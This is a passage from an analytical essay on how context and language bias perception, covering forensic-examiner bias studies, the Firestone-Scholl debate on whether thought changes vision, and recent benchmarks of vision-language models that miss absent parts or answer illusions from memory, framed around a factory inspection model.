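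5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.00046

or about 1 in 2,200. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, unless these prints were much harder than usual. The result says less about everyday casework, because examiners rarely hear that a pair of prints is a notorious mistake. That story, if true, would also have been excellent evidence that the prints did not match. The experts went wrong by presenting a conclusion that depended on the story as the outcome of examining the prints.

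A second experiment from 2006, by Dror and Charlton, used more ordinary context. Six experts re-examined prints from their own past cases, and the researchers sometimes led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that the experts changed 17 per cent of their earlier judgements. PsyBlog's *Fingerprints, Experts and Emotions* adds that four of the six contradicted themselves at least once. The 17 per cent rate is not far above the 10 per cent that might occur without misleading context, so this more realistic test suggests a much smaller effect.

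Later studies found that the effect varies with the person and the material. In *Testing Potential Contextual Bias Effects During Verification Stage* (2009), some participants learned of another examiner's conclusion before verifying it. Context influenced untrained people more than fingerprint specialists, and it made the specialists reluctant to declare a match. *Does Contextual Information Affect Expert Opinions?* (2006) describes earlier work by Dror in which emotional stories made people more likely to match ambiguous prints but had no effect when the prints clearly differed. A researcher who defended sequential unmasking in a commentary on Lockhart and Satya-Murti's *Diagnosing Crime and Diagnosing Disease* reported that context increased matches between fingerprints but not between bitemarks.

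*Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011) used evidence from a gang rape case in Georgia. One assailant had agreed to testify against the others in return for a lighter sentence, according to Forensic Resources' *DNA Mixture Analysis*. The original analysts, who had information about the case, concluded that one suspect "cannot be excluded" as a contributor to a sample containing DNA from several people. The researchers gave the same data to 17 other DNA examiners without the background information. Only one agreed with the original conclusion, according to Your Expert Witness' *Fallible DNA evidence can mean prison or freedom*. Four called the evidence inconclusive, and 12 excluded the suspect.

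This comparison is weaker than it looks because only two analysts had the context, as BlueSci (2012) notes, and they were not randomly assigned to it. They may also have differed from the 17 in training or in their laboratory's rules. The 17 disagreed among themselves even though none of them had the context. The study clearly shows that DNA mixtures leave room for judgement, but it is weaker evidence that the plea bargain influenced the original analysts.

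A systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, found 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines that showed an influence of confirmation bias. Together with the early experiments, this is good evidence that context can change expert judgements of difficult material, but it does not establish how often this happens in real cases.

### When context helps

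Some evidence from medicine points the other way. Loy and Irwig's 2004 systematic review covered studies in which the same readers interpreted diagnostic tests with and without clinical information. Overall, the readings were more accurate with the information. The benefit was smaller in studies that used patients' real clinical information than in those that made up the information for the experiment.

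These findings don't contradict the fingerprint experiments. Dror and his colleagues supplied false or irrelevant stories, whereas clinical information is usually true and relevant. *A Biased Opinion* shows both effects in one fingerprint task. Participants learned the result of a DNA test that agreed with the correct answer, contradicted it, or was inconclusive. On difficult pairs, misleading results could lower accuracy and correct ones could raise it.

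Context can therefore improve average accuracy and still do serious damage where it is wrong. Suppose a true work order makes an inspection model 2 percentage points more accurate and a false one makes it 30 points less accurate. If 95 per cent of work orders are true, the average change is

0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 30 = +0.4 points

The factory's overall score goes up, but the model gets much worse at catching faults that a technician missed. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the factory wants the inspection for.

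Some tasks can't be done properly without context. Spellman (2021) observes that certain forensic disciplines try to establish how something happened rather than who did it, and often need information that could also bias them. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in a letter to the editor about Dror and Kukucka's method, discuss the autopsy of George Floyd, who died after a police officer knelt on his neck. To avoid bias, the pathologist declined to watch the widely circulated video before the autopsy. The body showed fentanyl and heart disease but no obvious injury to the airway. Freeman and Strömmer argue that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are the starting point for the investigation and should not be hidden from the pathologist at any stage.

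They propose a way to tell relevant context from biasing context. Investigators imagine the same events with different people, such as a large black man kneeling on the neck of a slight white woman, and ask whether they would still reach the same conclusion. If changing someone's race or occupation would change the conclusion, that detail is biasing it. The restraint stays the same in both versions because it bears on the cause of death. This resembles the swap test for models, which keeps the photograph fixed and changes the words.

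Under a strict look-first rule, the pathologist would document the body, watch the video, and then examine the body again. The first examination could alter or destroy something that the video would have shown to be important. A photograph doesn't change when a model looks at it, so a second look carries little risk. A fresh call to the model can also describe the photograph without the text given to earlier calls, whereas a human expert can't forget the video.

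People can count context twice even when it is relevant, as with the operator's note about the valve. Knowing that a patient has a fever may well help a radiologist read a chest X-ray, but the doctor who ordered it also knows about the fever and may treat the reading as separate evidence.

The error grows with the number of experts. Dror calls this a bias snowball, in which supposedly separate pieces of evidence influence one another and each seems to confirm the rest. Suppose that a tip favours a suspect's guilt by 3:1 and that four examiners hear it. The material they examine tells them nothing either way, but each lets the tip into the report at full weight. A judge who starts from even odds and takes the four reports to be independent will calculate

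3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81

The odds of guilt appear to be 81:1, or almost 99 per cent, when the only real evidence is a tip that supports odds of 3:1, or 75 per cent. Checking each report for procedural errors might not reveal the problem. If the examiners had recorded their findings before hearing the tip, the judge could combine four uninformative records with one tip and arrive at 3:1.

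## Does language change what people see or only what they report?

The fingerprint and DNA experiments recorded examiners' conclusions, so they don't show whether the story about the Madrid case changed how the ridges looked to the five experts or only how the experts interpreted them. The difference matters here because human vision works well, which makes it a working example of either insulation from language or integration with it, depending on whether language changes what people see.

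Firestone and Scholl argued in 2016 that thinking does not change what people see. They counted more than 175 papers since 1995 reporting that thoughts, wishes, moods or words do change it. According to these papers, desirable objects look nearer, and a hill looks steeper to someone wearing a heavy backpack. Firestone and Scholl concluded that none of this work was compelling evidence for such effects. Pylyshyn had made his claim only about early vision, but they applied theirs to everything that people consciously see. The journal published their article with 34 commentaries by 103 researchers, many of whom disagreed strongly.

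### Six pitfalls

Firestone and Scholl traced the reports of effects on perception to six mistakes, which they called pitfalls. For each one, they described cases in which a follow-up experiment had provided a more ordinary explanation for the apparent effect.

People both see distances and make judgments about them, and many experiments don't separate the two. In one, people threw either a heavy or a light ball at a target and then estimated how far away it was. Those who threw the heavy ball gave larger estimates. Other researchers repeated this with two sets of instructions. The ball's weight made no difference when they asked how far away the target visually appeared, but it did when they asked people to take nonvisual factors into account. The people who threw the heavy ball in the original experiment probably judged the target to be farther away than it looked.

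Volunteers may also guess what the experimenter hopes to find. When experimenters handed people a backpack without explanation and asked how steep a hill was, more than three quarters guessed that the backpack was meant to change their answer. When the experimenters said that it held monitoring equipment, the backpack no longer affected people's estimates. Firestone and Scholl suspect a similar problem in a study of language. German speakers call the middle traffic light yellow, and Dutch speakers call it orange. When shown yellowish-orange discs in that position, German speakers classified more of them as yellow than Dutch speakers did. The discs may have looked yellower to the German speakers, or the German speakers may only have been using their usual word for that light.

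Pictures that differ in meaning usually differ in shading or shape too. Levin and Banaji reported in 2006 that a Black face looked darker than a White face of the same average brightness, an effect readers can see for themselves in the paper. Firestone and Scholl blurred the two pictures until most observers thought the faces belonged to people of the same race. Even those observers judged the blurred Black face to be darker, so some of the effect must come from how light and dark are distributed in the pictures.

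Attention explains other cases. Golfers who putt well judge the hole to be larger, but not if something hides the hole as they strike the ball.

Effects of memory can also be mistaken for effects on perception. In a 2014 experiment, people saw strings of letters for about a twentieth of a second and had to say whether each was a word. They did better with moral words such as "illegal" than with other words, and the researchers took this to mean that people see moral words more easily. But the moral words were related to one another, so each could have brought the next to mind. Firestone and Scholl got the same result with words about clothing and with words about transport. A classic 1947 study had a similar weakness. Bruner and Goodman reported that children saw coins as larger than cardboard discs of the same size, but later researchers could repeat this only when people judged the sizes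 from memory.

### The El Greco test

The remaining pitfall is to check only that an effect appears where a theory predicts it, and never that it disappears where the theory predicts it should. An eye defect that stretched everything El Greco saw would not explain the oddly long bodies in his paintings, although some people once thought it did. The defect would have stretched his view of the canvas as well as the model, so he would have had to paint the figure in normal proportions to make the two match.

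Firestone and Scholl turned this into an experiment. An earlier study had found that people who thought about an unethical act they had committed gave a lower number when rating the brightness of a room. Suppose guilt really does make everything look 10 per cent darker. A room with a brightness of 50 then looks like 45, and the person gives a lower rating. Now replace the numbers with a row of grey patches and ask which one matches the room. A patch of brightness p looks like 0.9p, so the person chooses the patch for which

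0.9p = 0.9 × 50

which gives p = 50. Someone with a clear conscience would choose the same patch. The 0.9 cancels, as any other factor would. If guilt changes how things look, the effect should therefore disappear with the grey patches. It didn't. People who had thought about an unethical act still chose a darker patch, so guilt had changed their answers by some other route.

Firestone and Scholl found the same thing with doorways. People holding a wide rod across their bodies judge a doorway-like gap to be narrower, supposedly because the rod makes it harder to walk through. They still did so when they answered by adjusting the width of a second gap, even though that gap should have looked narrower too, cancelling the effect. Sixteen commentators objected that people intended to walk through only the first gap. Firestone and Scholl replied that they had asked people to imagine walking through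 both.

The test is useful because it can rule out a perceptual explanation by finding an effect, which is usually easier than establishing that there is none. But it works only if the measuring instrument is distorted as much as the thing it measures, so that the two distortions cancel. In a 1965 experiment, people adjusted the colour of a background until it matched a shape, and they chose a redder background for a heart than for a circle or a square. The background was not a heart, so any distortion in the heart's colour would not have cancelled, and the test can't show whether the heart looked redder.

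### What the commentators replied

Levin, Baker and Banaji defended the work on faces by showing that the blurring had left some information about race. When people had to choose which of the two blurred faces was Black, 75 to 80 per cent chose correctly. Firestone and Scholl answered that people can make this choice correctly without having noticed race beforehand.

The commentators had a stronger point about another of their experiments. Everyone in it saw the same ambiguous face, but the experimenters told one group that the face was Black and the other that it was White. The first group judged it to be darker. Only the words changed, as in the swap test for models, so differences between pictures can't explain the result. Firestone and Scholl objected to Levin and Banaji's further experiments on other grounds. The observers knew that the study was about the shading of faces of different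 races, which encouraged them to give the expected answer. The effect also appeared when people reported a face's lightness by adjusting a copy of that same face, where a perceptual effect should have cancelled out.

Lupyan, who proposed the label-feedback hypothesis, accepted that many of the criticised studies were flawed. But he objected that Firestone and Scholl dismissed the rest as "just" attention or "just" memory, as if these were separate from seeing. He and Spivey had asked people to find an odd symbol among its mirror images. People who were told to think of the symbols as rotated 2s and 5s found it faster. Other researchers then kept a picture of the target on the screen during the search, and the advantage disappeared, which suggested that the labels had helped people remember what they were looking for. Lupyan replied that the picture had mostly slowed down the people who had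 the labels, and that holding a shape in visual memory is itself partly perceptual.

Beck and Clevenger made a similar point about attention. When people search video clips for humans or for vehicles, cells throughout the object-recognising part of the visual cortex become more responsive to the target, so this kind of attention changes how the brain processes the image. Firestone and Scholl had compared simple shifts of attention to turning off the lights, which changes only the input to vision. But they had already granted that attention can work in richer ways, and insisted only that researchers rule out the simple kind first.

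Several commentators relied on the many nerve fibres that carry signals from higher brain areas back to lower ones. Firestone and Scholl thought this explained too little. A theory in which everything influences everything must also explain why illusions persist when people know the truth. If the theory is compatible with illusions either persisting or disappearing, it doesn't predict which will happen. In *Cognitive penetration and top-down modulation in visual perception*, Gatzia distinguishes feedback within the visual system from the influence of a person's beliefs. The inside of a hollow mask usually looks like an ordinary face that sticks out. People with schizophrenia are less prone to this illusion, and brain scans have linked their resistance to weaker feedback from higher areas. So feedback helps produce ordinary vision, including illusions like this one.

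Gatzia also discusses an experiment similar to the problem of the work order. People looked at a photograph of a woman's face and said she was afraid. Others first heard that she had booked a table at an expensive restaurant and had waited for over an hour while the staff seated other customers. They said the same face was angry. The philosophers Marchi and Newen concluded that the story had changed how the face looked. Gatzia thinks it more probably brought memories of anger to mind, which made people recognise anger without changing what they saw. The results fit both accounts, and in either case the story changed what people reported.

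Firestone and Scholl also offered a reason why closed vision would be useful, which they credit to their colleague Alan Gilchrist. A government might gain in the short term by distorting the news, but it does better in the long run with a free press, because nobody knows in advance what people will need the news for. Likewise, someone may look at a hill while planning to climb it and later need it as a refuge from a flood. If tiredness had made the hill look taller, they might expect it to be safer than it is. A visual report on a gearbox may also have several uses. However, this argument gives no reason to think that evolution built human vision this way.

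### Russian blues

Russian has no single everyday word for blue, so speakers have to choose between *goluboy* (light blue) and *siniy* (dark blue). As Xie and Alanwar recount, Winawer and colleagues found in 2007 that Russian speakers tell two blues apart faster when the colours fall on opposite sides of this boundary than when both fall on the same side. The advantage disappeared when the speakers did a verbal task at the same time, but not when they did a spatial task.

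The comparison between the two tasks implies that language affected performance while people were judging the colours. If years of speaking Russian had permanently changed their colour vision, a few minutes of verbal distraction shouldn't change it back. The comparison also makes it harder to attribute the result to the choice of colours. If the cross-boundary pairs had simply been easier to tell apart, they would have stayed easier during the verbal task.

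It is less clear that the words changed how the blues looked. The experiment measured response times, which depend on what people decide as well as on what they see. If a speaker silently names both colours and the names differ, the speaker has a second reason to say that the colours differ and can answer sooner, even if the blues look the way they would to anyone else. A verbal task would block this silent naming, so both accounts predict the result.

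Later studies have mostly failed to confirm a related finding that once seemed to give better evidence. In 2006 Gilbert and colleagues reported that the boundary between two colour words had a stronger effect in the right half of the visual field. That is what should happen if language was responsible, because the right half projects to the left half of the brain, which handles most language in most people. But one team ran ten versions of the original experiments with 230 observers and found category effects in both halves of the visual field, with no difference between them. A visual-search study found no effect at the boundary between green and blue on either side, and a direct replication of the original task also failed.

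Xie and Alanwar therefore rely on the Russian result and not on the asymmetry. That is reasonable, but losing the asymmetry seriously weakens the case that language affects colour vision. Without it, a category effect could come from some feature of colour vision unrelated to words, and only experiments that interfere with language can show otherwise.

### Hearing the name of an invisible picture

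Lupyan and Ward (2013) showed volunteers pictures that were barely visible or invisible. They used continuous flash suppression, in which rapidly flashing patterns shown to one eye can keep a person from noticing a still picture shown to the other. The volunteers had to say whether a picture was there, and they did this better when they first heard the name of what it showed, such as "kangaroo".

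People might say yes more often after hearing a name simply because it leads them to expect a picture. Researchers deal with this by measuring sensitivity, which also takes false alarms into account:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Sensitivity is measured by d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the proportion of trials with a picture on which the person says yes, F is the same proportion for trials without one, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. In an invented example, H is 50 per cent and F is 10 per cent without a name, so d′ is about 1.3. If the name only makes the person more willing to say yes, H might rise to 66 per cent and F to 19 per cent, which leaves d′ at about 1.3. If H rises to 66 per cent and F stays at 10 per cent, d′ rises to about 1.7, and the person has become better at telling the two kinds of trial apart. Lupyan and Ward found an increase in sensitivity.

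Firestone and Scholl accept the result but attribute it to memory. They argue that people pick up a faint trace of the picture, and that the name activates a stored memory of what a kangaroo looks like, which makes the trace easier to recognise. Lupyan replied that he and Ward had given the same explanation. They disagree only about whether to call the stored appearance part of vision. An engineer can leave that question aside, since on both accounts a word helped people detect something that was really there.

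The benefit depends on the word being right. According to Xie and Alanwar, people who say an object's name aloud find it faster among other objects, but this benefit shrinks as the name fits the object less well, and eventually saying the name slows them down. In the factory, a true work order might therefore help an inspector judge a dark photograph, while a false one might make the inspector's judgment worse.

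### The colour of a grey banana

When people adjust a picture of a banana until it looks grey, their settings suggest that a truly grey banana looks slightly yellow to them. Firestone and Scholl report that in these studies people judged a grey banana to be more than 20 per cent yellow, far above the smallest colour difference people can detect.

Firestone and Scholl are suspicious of the claim that knowing bananas are yellow makes a grey picture of one look yellow. They argue that the reported effect is large enough for anyone to see, yet predict that readers who look at such a picture won't notice any yellow. Most discoveries in vision science come with pictures in which readers can see the effect for themselves, such as the Müller-Lyer lines, but very few of the reported effects of thought on vision do. Lupyan counts the banana effect among the well-controlled results, and says that knowing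 an object's colour also affects the coloured afterimages people see after staring at it.

In another commentary, the philosopher Ned Block suggests that mental imagery could explain some of these findings. People who look at a heart may imagine red and project it onto the shape. He accepts that this would be a direct effect of thought on something like perception. But imagery takes effort and a second or more to form, so he thinks researchers could exclude it and still find a real boundary between perception and thought. Gatzia argues that the colour findings make better sense without cognitive penetration.

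Whatever the explanation, the banana result is weak evidence about language, because the volunteers could have learned that bananas are yellow just by seeing them. The equivalent in a model is an expectation learned in training.

### Stroke patients and the link to language

*Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses brain scans and three computer vision models that had the same architecture but different training. MoCo learned from images alone, ResNet learned to assign one-word labels, and CLIP learned from captions. The researchers tested which model organised objects most like the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, the region on the underside of the brain that people use to recognise objects.

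A brain scan and a neural network don't share any units, so the researchers couldn't compare them directly. Instead, they measured how differently each system responded to the two objects in every possible pair. The 95 objects form 4,465 pairs, which gave the researchers a list of 4,465 differences for the brain and another for each model. Two lists correlate if the difference is small in both for pairs like a cat and a dog, and large in both for pairs like a cat and a hammer. To isolate what captions contribute, the researchers calculated how well CLIP's list matched the brain's after removing everything that the other two models could explain.

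*Language modulates vision* (Chen, Liu and colleagues) found that CLIP explained additional brain activity in all four of its datasets. The datasets covered 26 hearing people who named pictures aloud, 32 deaf people who named them in sign language, 33 people who judged whether grey fruits and vegetables are normally red, and three people who viewed thousands of photographs of 720 objects. In the three larger groups, the additional match was stronger in the left half of the brain, as expected if it came from language. In the 2025 preprint, all three people in the smallest dataset also showed a stronger match on the left. In the journal version, none of them did, and in one the match tended to be stronger on the right.

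Such a match doesn't prove that language shapes the visual cortex. CLIP's training images were far more varied than those used for the other two models. Captions also record relationships that exist without language, such as the one between a hammer and a hand. When an earlier study by other researchers compared two models trained on the same images, one with captions and one without, the captioned model's advantage shrank.

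Chen, Liu and colleagues therefore studied 33 people whose strokes had spared the visual region but had damaged its connections to language areas to varying degrees. The patients did the task with grey fruit and vegetables. The researchers used a scan of how water moves along nerve fibres to estimate how intact each connection was. Patients with less damage to the connection with the left angular gyrus, a region active in language, had visual activity that looked more like CLIP and less like MoCo. The correlations were 0.41 for CLIP and −0.51 for MoCo, after allowing for the total size of the damage. Connections to the same region on the right side of the brain showed no such pattern.

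This is better evidence than a comparison of models alone, but the researchers tested connections to six language areas and only this one gave a significant result, with a p-value of 0.020. They did not correct for having run six tests. If there were no real relationship anywhere and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be

1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 0.11

or about one in nine. A separate search across the whole brain also picked out the area near the left angular gyrus, which gives some reassurance, although it used the same 33 patients.

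The result also provides little evidence about what people experience when they see. The patients answered 90 per cent of the questions correctly and the healthy volunteers 92 per cent, so the damage had no clear effect on performance. Participants had to recall the normal colour of each fruit, and brain scans of this kind follow changes in blood flow over several seconds, so the activity may include thinking about the fruit as well as looking at it. Finally, the region is involved in recognising objects, and Pylyshyn had always accepted that knowledge could influence recognition.

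The study also does not settle when language has its influence. Chen and colleagues give two interpretations in the preprint. Language areas may send signals to the visual cortex while a person is looking, and damage interrupts those signals. Or the visual cortex may have reorganised itself in the roughly three months since the stroke, after losing contact with those areas. They conclude that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for activity in this region, and note that monkeys, which have no language, organise objects in much the same way.

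### Two effects that aren't about seeing

The Stroop effect is probably the most famous case of a word interfering with a visual task. In the original experiment, people took 63.3 seconds to name the colours of 100 plain squares. They took 110.3 seconds to name the ink colours of 100 words for other colours, such as "red" printed in green, which is almost half a second longer per item. Children who can't yet read show little interference.

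The Stroop effect, such as the delay in naming the green ink of the word "red", is better described as interference with a response, although Xie and Alanwar call it the oldest demonstration that a learned code intrudes on perception. The ink still looks green, and nearly anyone would say so if they had time. People are slow because reading is so well practised that the answer "red" is ready first, and they have to hold it back. If the word had changed the colour they saw, they would confidently give the wrong answer. The original experiment also found that the colour of the ink did not slow people down when they read the words, which fits a fast habit interfering with a slower one.

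Verbal overshadowing is an effect of language on memory. People who watch a video of a crime and then describe the criminal's face are later worse at picking the person out of a line-up than people who don't describe it. The original experiments found that accuracy dropped by 22 to 25 percentage points. When 31 laboratories repeated the experiment with the description straight after the video, the drop was only 4 points. When 22 laboratories had people wait 20 minutes before describing the face, as in one of the original experiments, the drop was 16 points.

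Describing a face from memory affects how well people later identify it in a line-up. The description comes after they have seen the face, so it can't change how they saw it, but it may change what they remember or how they choose from the line-up.

### What each side can claim

In a review, Slivac, Hagoort and Flecken state that language reliably modifies perceptual processes, though researchers still debate how. Firestone and Scholl would dispute that these effects are perceptual, but few would deny that words change how people perform on visual tasks.

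The Russian speakers' advantage, which depends on having language available during the task, and the benefit of hearing an object's name clearly occur at the moment of looking. The restaurant story affects what people say about a face just as quickly. These effects appear in response times, detection of barely visible pictures, and interpretation of an ambiguous expression. None of the experiments on colours, names or stroke patients made people overlook a plainly visible object or see one that wasn't there. The two largest numbers, from Stroop's experiment and the line-ups, measure effects on response and memory.

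Defenders of insulation can claim that words have little effect on human vision in good conditions, and that people who know about an illusion can still see it. Defenders of integration can claim that a correct word improves sensitivity when the image is poor. The evidence for this improvement comes mainly from cases in which the word was correct, so it is less clear how much a wrong word harms perception.

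Neither side can claim that language has no influence on recognition. Firestone and Scholl defend their thesis against many experiments by treating recognition as partly a matter of memory, which they agree is open to all kinds of influence. An inspector who reports a missing clip has to recognise that a particular dark shape is an empty slot. So even if Firestone and Scholl are right about everything else, human vision is an example of insulated seeing followed by recognition that language can influence. A model that recognised a missing clip without any influence from the work order would be more insulated than people are.

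## Where current models lose the image to words and expectations

When an inspection model reports that a clip is present but the photograph shows an empty slot, the error may have arisen at any of three stages. The vision encoder may have failed to record the empty slot. The encoder may have recorded it, but the image tokens may have lost that information as they mixed with text inside the language model. Or the image tokens may have kept it to the end, but the model may have based its answer on the work order or a learned prior, an expectation picked up in training, such as that gearbox housings have clips. Keeping text out of the encoder helps only if text caused the encoder to miss the empty slot.

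### How well models see now

Current models answer most easy visual questions correctly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. More than half of the questions came with an image. The five best models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts.

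The questions came in groups of four similar versions. A stricter score gave credit only if a model answered all four versions correctly on four attempts each. The five best models averaged 85.8 per cent on this score. On the visual questions, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2 per cent, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62.4, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, scored 4.1. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right on 97.8 per cent of single attempts and only 97.9 per cent when allowed four attempts at each question, so asking again would catch few of its mistakes.

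Kelly and colleagues attributed 73 per cent of wrong answers to errors in visual perception, most often because a model misjudged a position or direction or miscounted objects. Longer reasoning did little to prevent these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its strict score by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3.1 points on visual ones. In 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model answered a more familiar version of the question, such as by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose conditions had changed.

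Another model assigned these labels by reading wrong answers alongside the images. That method can't locate the fault, because a count that is one too low looks the same whether the encoder missed an object or the language model ignored it. *HumanSightBench* (2026) includes an example of "prior substitution" that GPT-6-Astra and three other models all got wrong, but it doesn't establish what caused such errors or how common they are. To locate the fault, researchers have to change the words while keeping the image fixed, or examine the model's internal vectors.

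### Illusions that survive the truth

Fodor's shortest argument for encapsulation was the persistence of the Müller-Lyer illusion. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tested whether illusions persist in the same way in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without extended reasoning. Watanabe drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions. Each illusion had a normal version, a reversed version, and a control without the features that cause it. In the reversed Müller-Lyer figure, for example, the fins make the other line look longer.

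Watanabe asked about every picture in eight ways. For the Müller-Lyer figure, these were:

1. a false statement that one line is longer, followed by "Even so, which line looks longer?"
2. the plain question "Which line looks longer?"
3. the question with a warning not to be fooled by appearances
4. the question "Which line is actually longer?"
5. the question about looks, with a statement that the picture is an illusion
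6. the same, with the kind of illusion
7. the same, with the illusion's name
8. a true statement that the lines are equal, followed by "Even so, which line looks longer?"

With three wordings of each and 16 repetitions, this produced 460,800 answers.

When asked which line was actually longer, or the equivalent question for another figure, the models rarely gave the illusory answer. Haiku without reasoning gave it 13 per cent of the time, and the other three settings gave it 3 per cent or less. When asked how the picture looked, the models gave the illusory answer 71 to 89 per cent of the time even after Watanabe had told them the truth.

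The words "even so" invite a model to name one of the lines, so that percentage could be misleading. Watanabe therefore also looked only at answers that named a side, and calculated

D = (answers naming the illusion's side) / (all answers naming a side)

A model that always answers "top" scores 0.5, because reversing the figure moves the illusion to the other line. Sonnet with reasoning scored 0.81 on the plain question and 0.85 after Watanabe told it the truth. Haiku without reasoning scored about 0.55 both times, close to chance.

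False statements had little effect on the illusions either. When Watanabe said that the other line was longer, more than 80 per cent of the answers that named a side still named the line that the illusion makes look longer. On the control pictures, where nothing made either line look longer, Sonnet agreed with the false statement more often, in 84 per cent of its answers that named a side.

This looks like encapsulation, with the separation the factory supervisor wants. The models' account of how the lines look does not change when the text says the lines are equal, and the models can separately say that the lines are equal.

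But a model could give all these answers from memory. Descriptions of the Müller-Lyer figure usually mention that the lines are equal and that one looks longer. A model that has learned such descriptions has no reason to change its answer when told that the lines are equal. The reversed pictures don't rule this out, because the descriptions also cover which fins make a line look longer. Watanabe accepts that the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

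The control pictures show that at least some of the answers come from memory. In the Kanizsa figure, three discs with wedges cut out make people see a triangle that isn't there. Watanabe turned the wedges outwards, which removes the triangle, but the models still reported one at least 90 per cent of the time. They also gave the illusory answer to the control versions of the Fraser spiral, the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern, and Haiku did the same for the rotating snakes. In a check before the main experiment, summaries of the models' reasoning showed that they named the illusion and its typical answer before answering.

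Memory might also explain why the models said that the lines were really equal, since the lines in the famous Müller-Lyer figure always are. Watanabe included real differences of 10 per cent only in control pictures, where the models usually detected them. So nobody has shown that these models would notice a real difference between two lines with Müller-Lyer fins.

An inspection model could ignore a false work order only because it reports what gearboxes usually look like, regardless of what the photograph shows. That would be as bad as relying on the work order.

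### Two readings in the encoder, one in the answer

In *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, Agate (2026) examined how the model LLaVA-1.6-7B describes ambiguous pictures. One was a Necker cube, a wire-frame drawing that people can see as a cube from above or from below. When Agate asked what was in the picture, the model mentioned neither view in any of its 40 descriptions. When asked whether the cube was "viewed from above or from below", it chose each about half the time.

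This model's encoder takes no text, so the question can't have changed the encoding. To test whether the encoding already favoured one interpretation, Agate trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each patch vector as a mixture of a few features from a large set. Agate used unambiguous pictures to identify 15 features that respond to ducks and 15 that respond to rabbits, and did the same for five other types of ambiguous figure. Features for both interpretations were active in 50 of the 69 ambiguous pictures, including all 12 versions of the duck-rabbit, even though the model called those ducks 92 per cent of the time.

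The total of 50 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Agate counted the rabbit features as active if they exceeded their median level on plain pictures of ducks, a test that about half of those pictures also pass. The duck-rabbits are stronger evidence, since all 12 passed when about half would by chance.

Agate then strengthened the rabbit features, and the model labeled a third of the duck-rabbit pictures as rabbits. Strengthening features never made the model choose an interpretation for pictures that could show either a young woman or an old one. So in this model, much of the choice between interpretations happens after the encoder, where the question can influence it, though other models may differ.

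### Missing parts

Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested something much closer to the gearbox problem in *MissingBench-Verified*. They removed one essential part at a time, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout, from 175 photographs of ordinary objects, making 452 edited pictures. In October 2026 they showed nine models each edited picture and its original separately, and asked whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

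The models were right about 94 to 100 per cent of the originals, but they answered "not visible" for only 40 to 70 per cent of the edited pictures. When they were wrong, they more often called the missing part clearly visible than hard to see. Three people who didn't know which pictures were edited gave the right answer for 98 per cent of the edited ones. That figure slightly overstates human accuracy, because the researchers redid any edit that at least two of the three got wrong.

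All nine models missed the same 73 parts. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would all have missed the same part less than once in 452 pictures. A factory that used one of these models to check another would therefore catch fewer mistakes than their individual error rates suggest. The nine did not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the best current models may do better.

Naming the part in the question might have suggested that it was there, so Luo and colleagues asked five of the models to list every part they could see. The models listed the missing part for 20 to 49 per cent of the edited pictures. They also left out 10 to 14 per cent of the parts that were present in the originals, so they probably left out some of the missing parts by accident too. After the researchers corrected for this, the models detected 40 to 67 per cent of the missing parts and ranked in the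 same order as before. Only Claude Sonnet 5.5 did much better without the part's name, with 62 per cent against 54. Asking an open question, as Dror recommends for witnesses, therefore wouldn't solve most of this problem.

The researchers also tested whether correct information would help. They gave the models a made-up object detector report in which the part was not found. In one version, the report came before the question. In the other, the model answered first, and the researchers then sent a new request with the picture, the model's answer and the report, asking it to reconsider. The table gives the percentage of edited pictures for which each model answered "not visible", and the percentage of its initial mistakes that remained after it reconsidered.

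| Model | No report | Report before the question | Report after the first answer | Mistakes that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.1 | 74.8 | 76.3 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 60.4 | 63.5 | 76.3 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.2 | 55.3 | 61.5 | 84.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.0 | 60.6 | 63.7 | 68.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.9 | 52.4 | 62.6 | 67.9 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 46.2 | 56.9 | 61.9 | 70.5 |
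| Kimi K2.5 | 45.1 | 55.5 | 75.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42.7 | 52.9 | 59.7 | 70.5 |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 39.6 | 47.1 | 57.7 | 73.7 |

The detector's report helped every model more when it came after the model's first answer than when it came before the question. This gives some support for looking first and reading the context afterwards, but the later version also asked the model to reconsider, which might have helped on its own. The researchers gave the report only with edited pictures, so it was always true. A model that believed every report would have scored 100 per cent, so the experiment can't show whether the models looked more carefully or deferred to the detector.

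Real detectors would have helped less than the made-up one. Luo and colleagues tried three that search for any object a user names. At their usual settings, two still reported the missing part in 74 and 89 per cent of the edited pictures. The third overlooked most parts even when they were present.

### Whether the model had registered the gap

Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model, answered "not visible" for only 29 per cent of the edited pictures. Luo and colleagues tested whether the information was present in the model but unused. They trained a probe to tell edited pictures from originals using the model's internal vector just before it began its answer. They scored the probe by how often it ranked a random edited picture above a random original, so 0.5 is chance. From the second layer onwards, the probe scored between 0.89 and 0.94.

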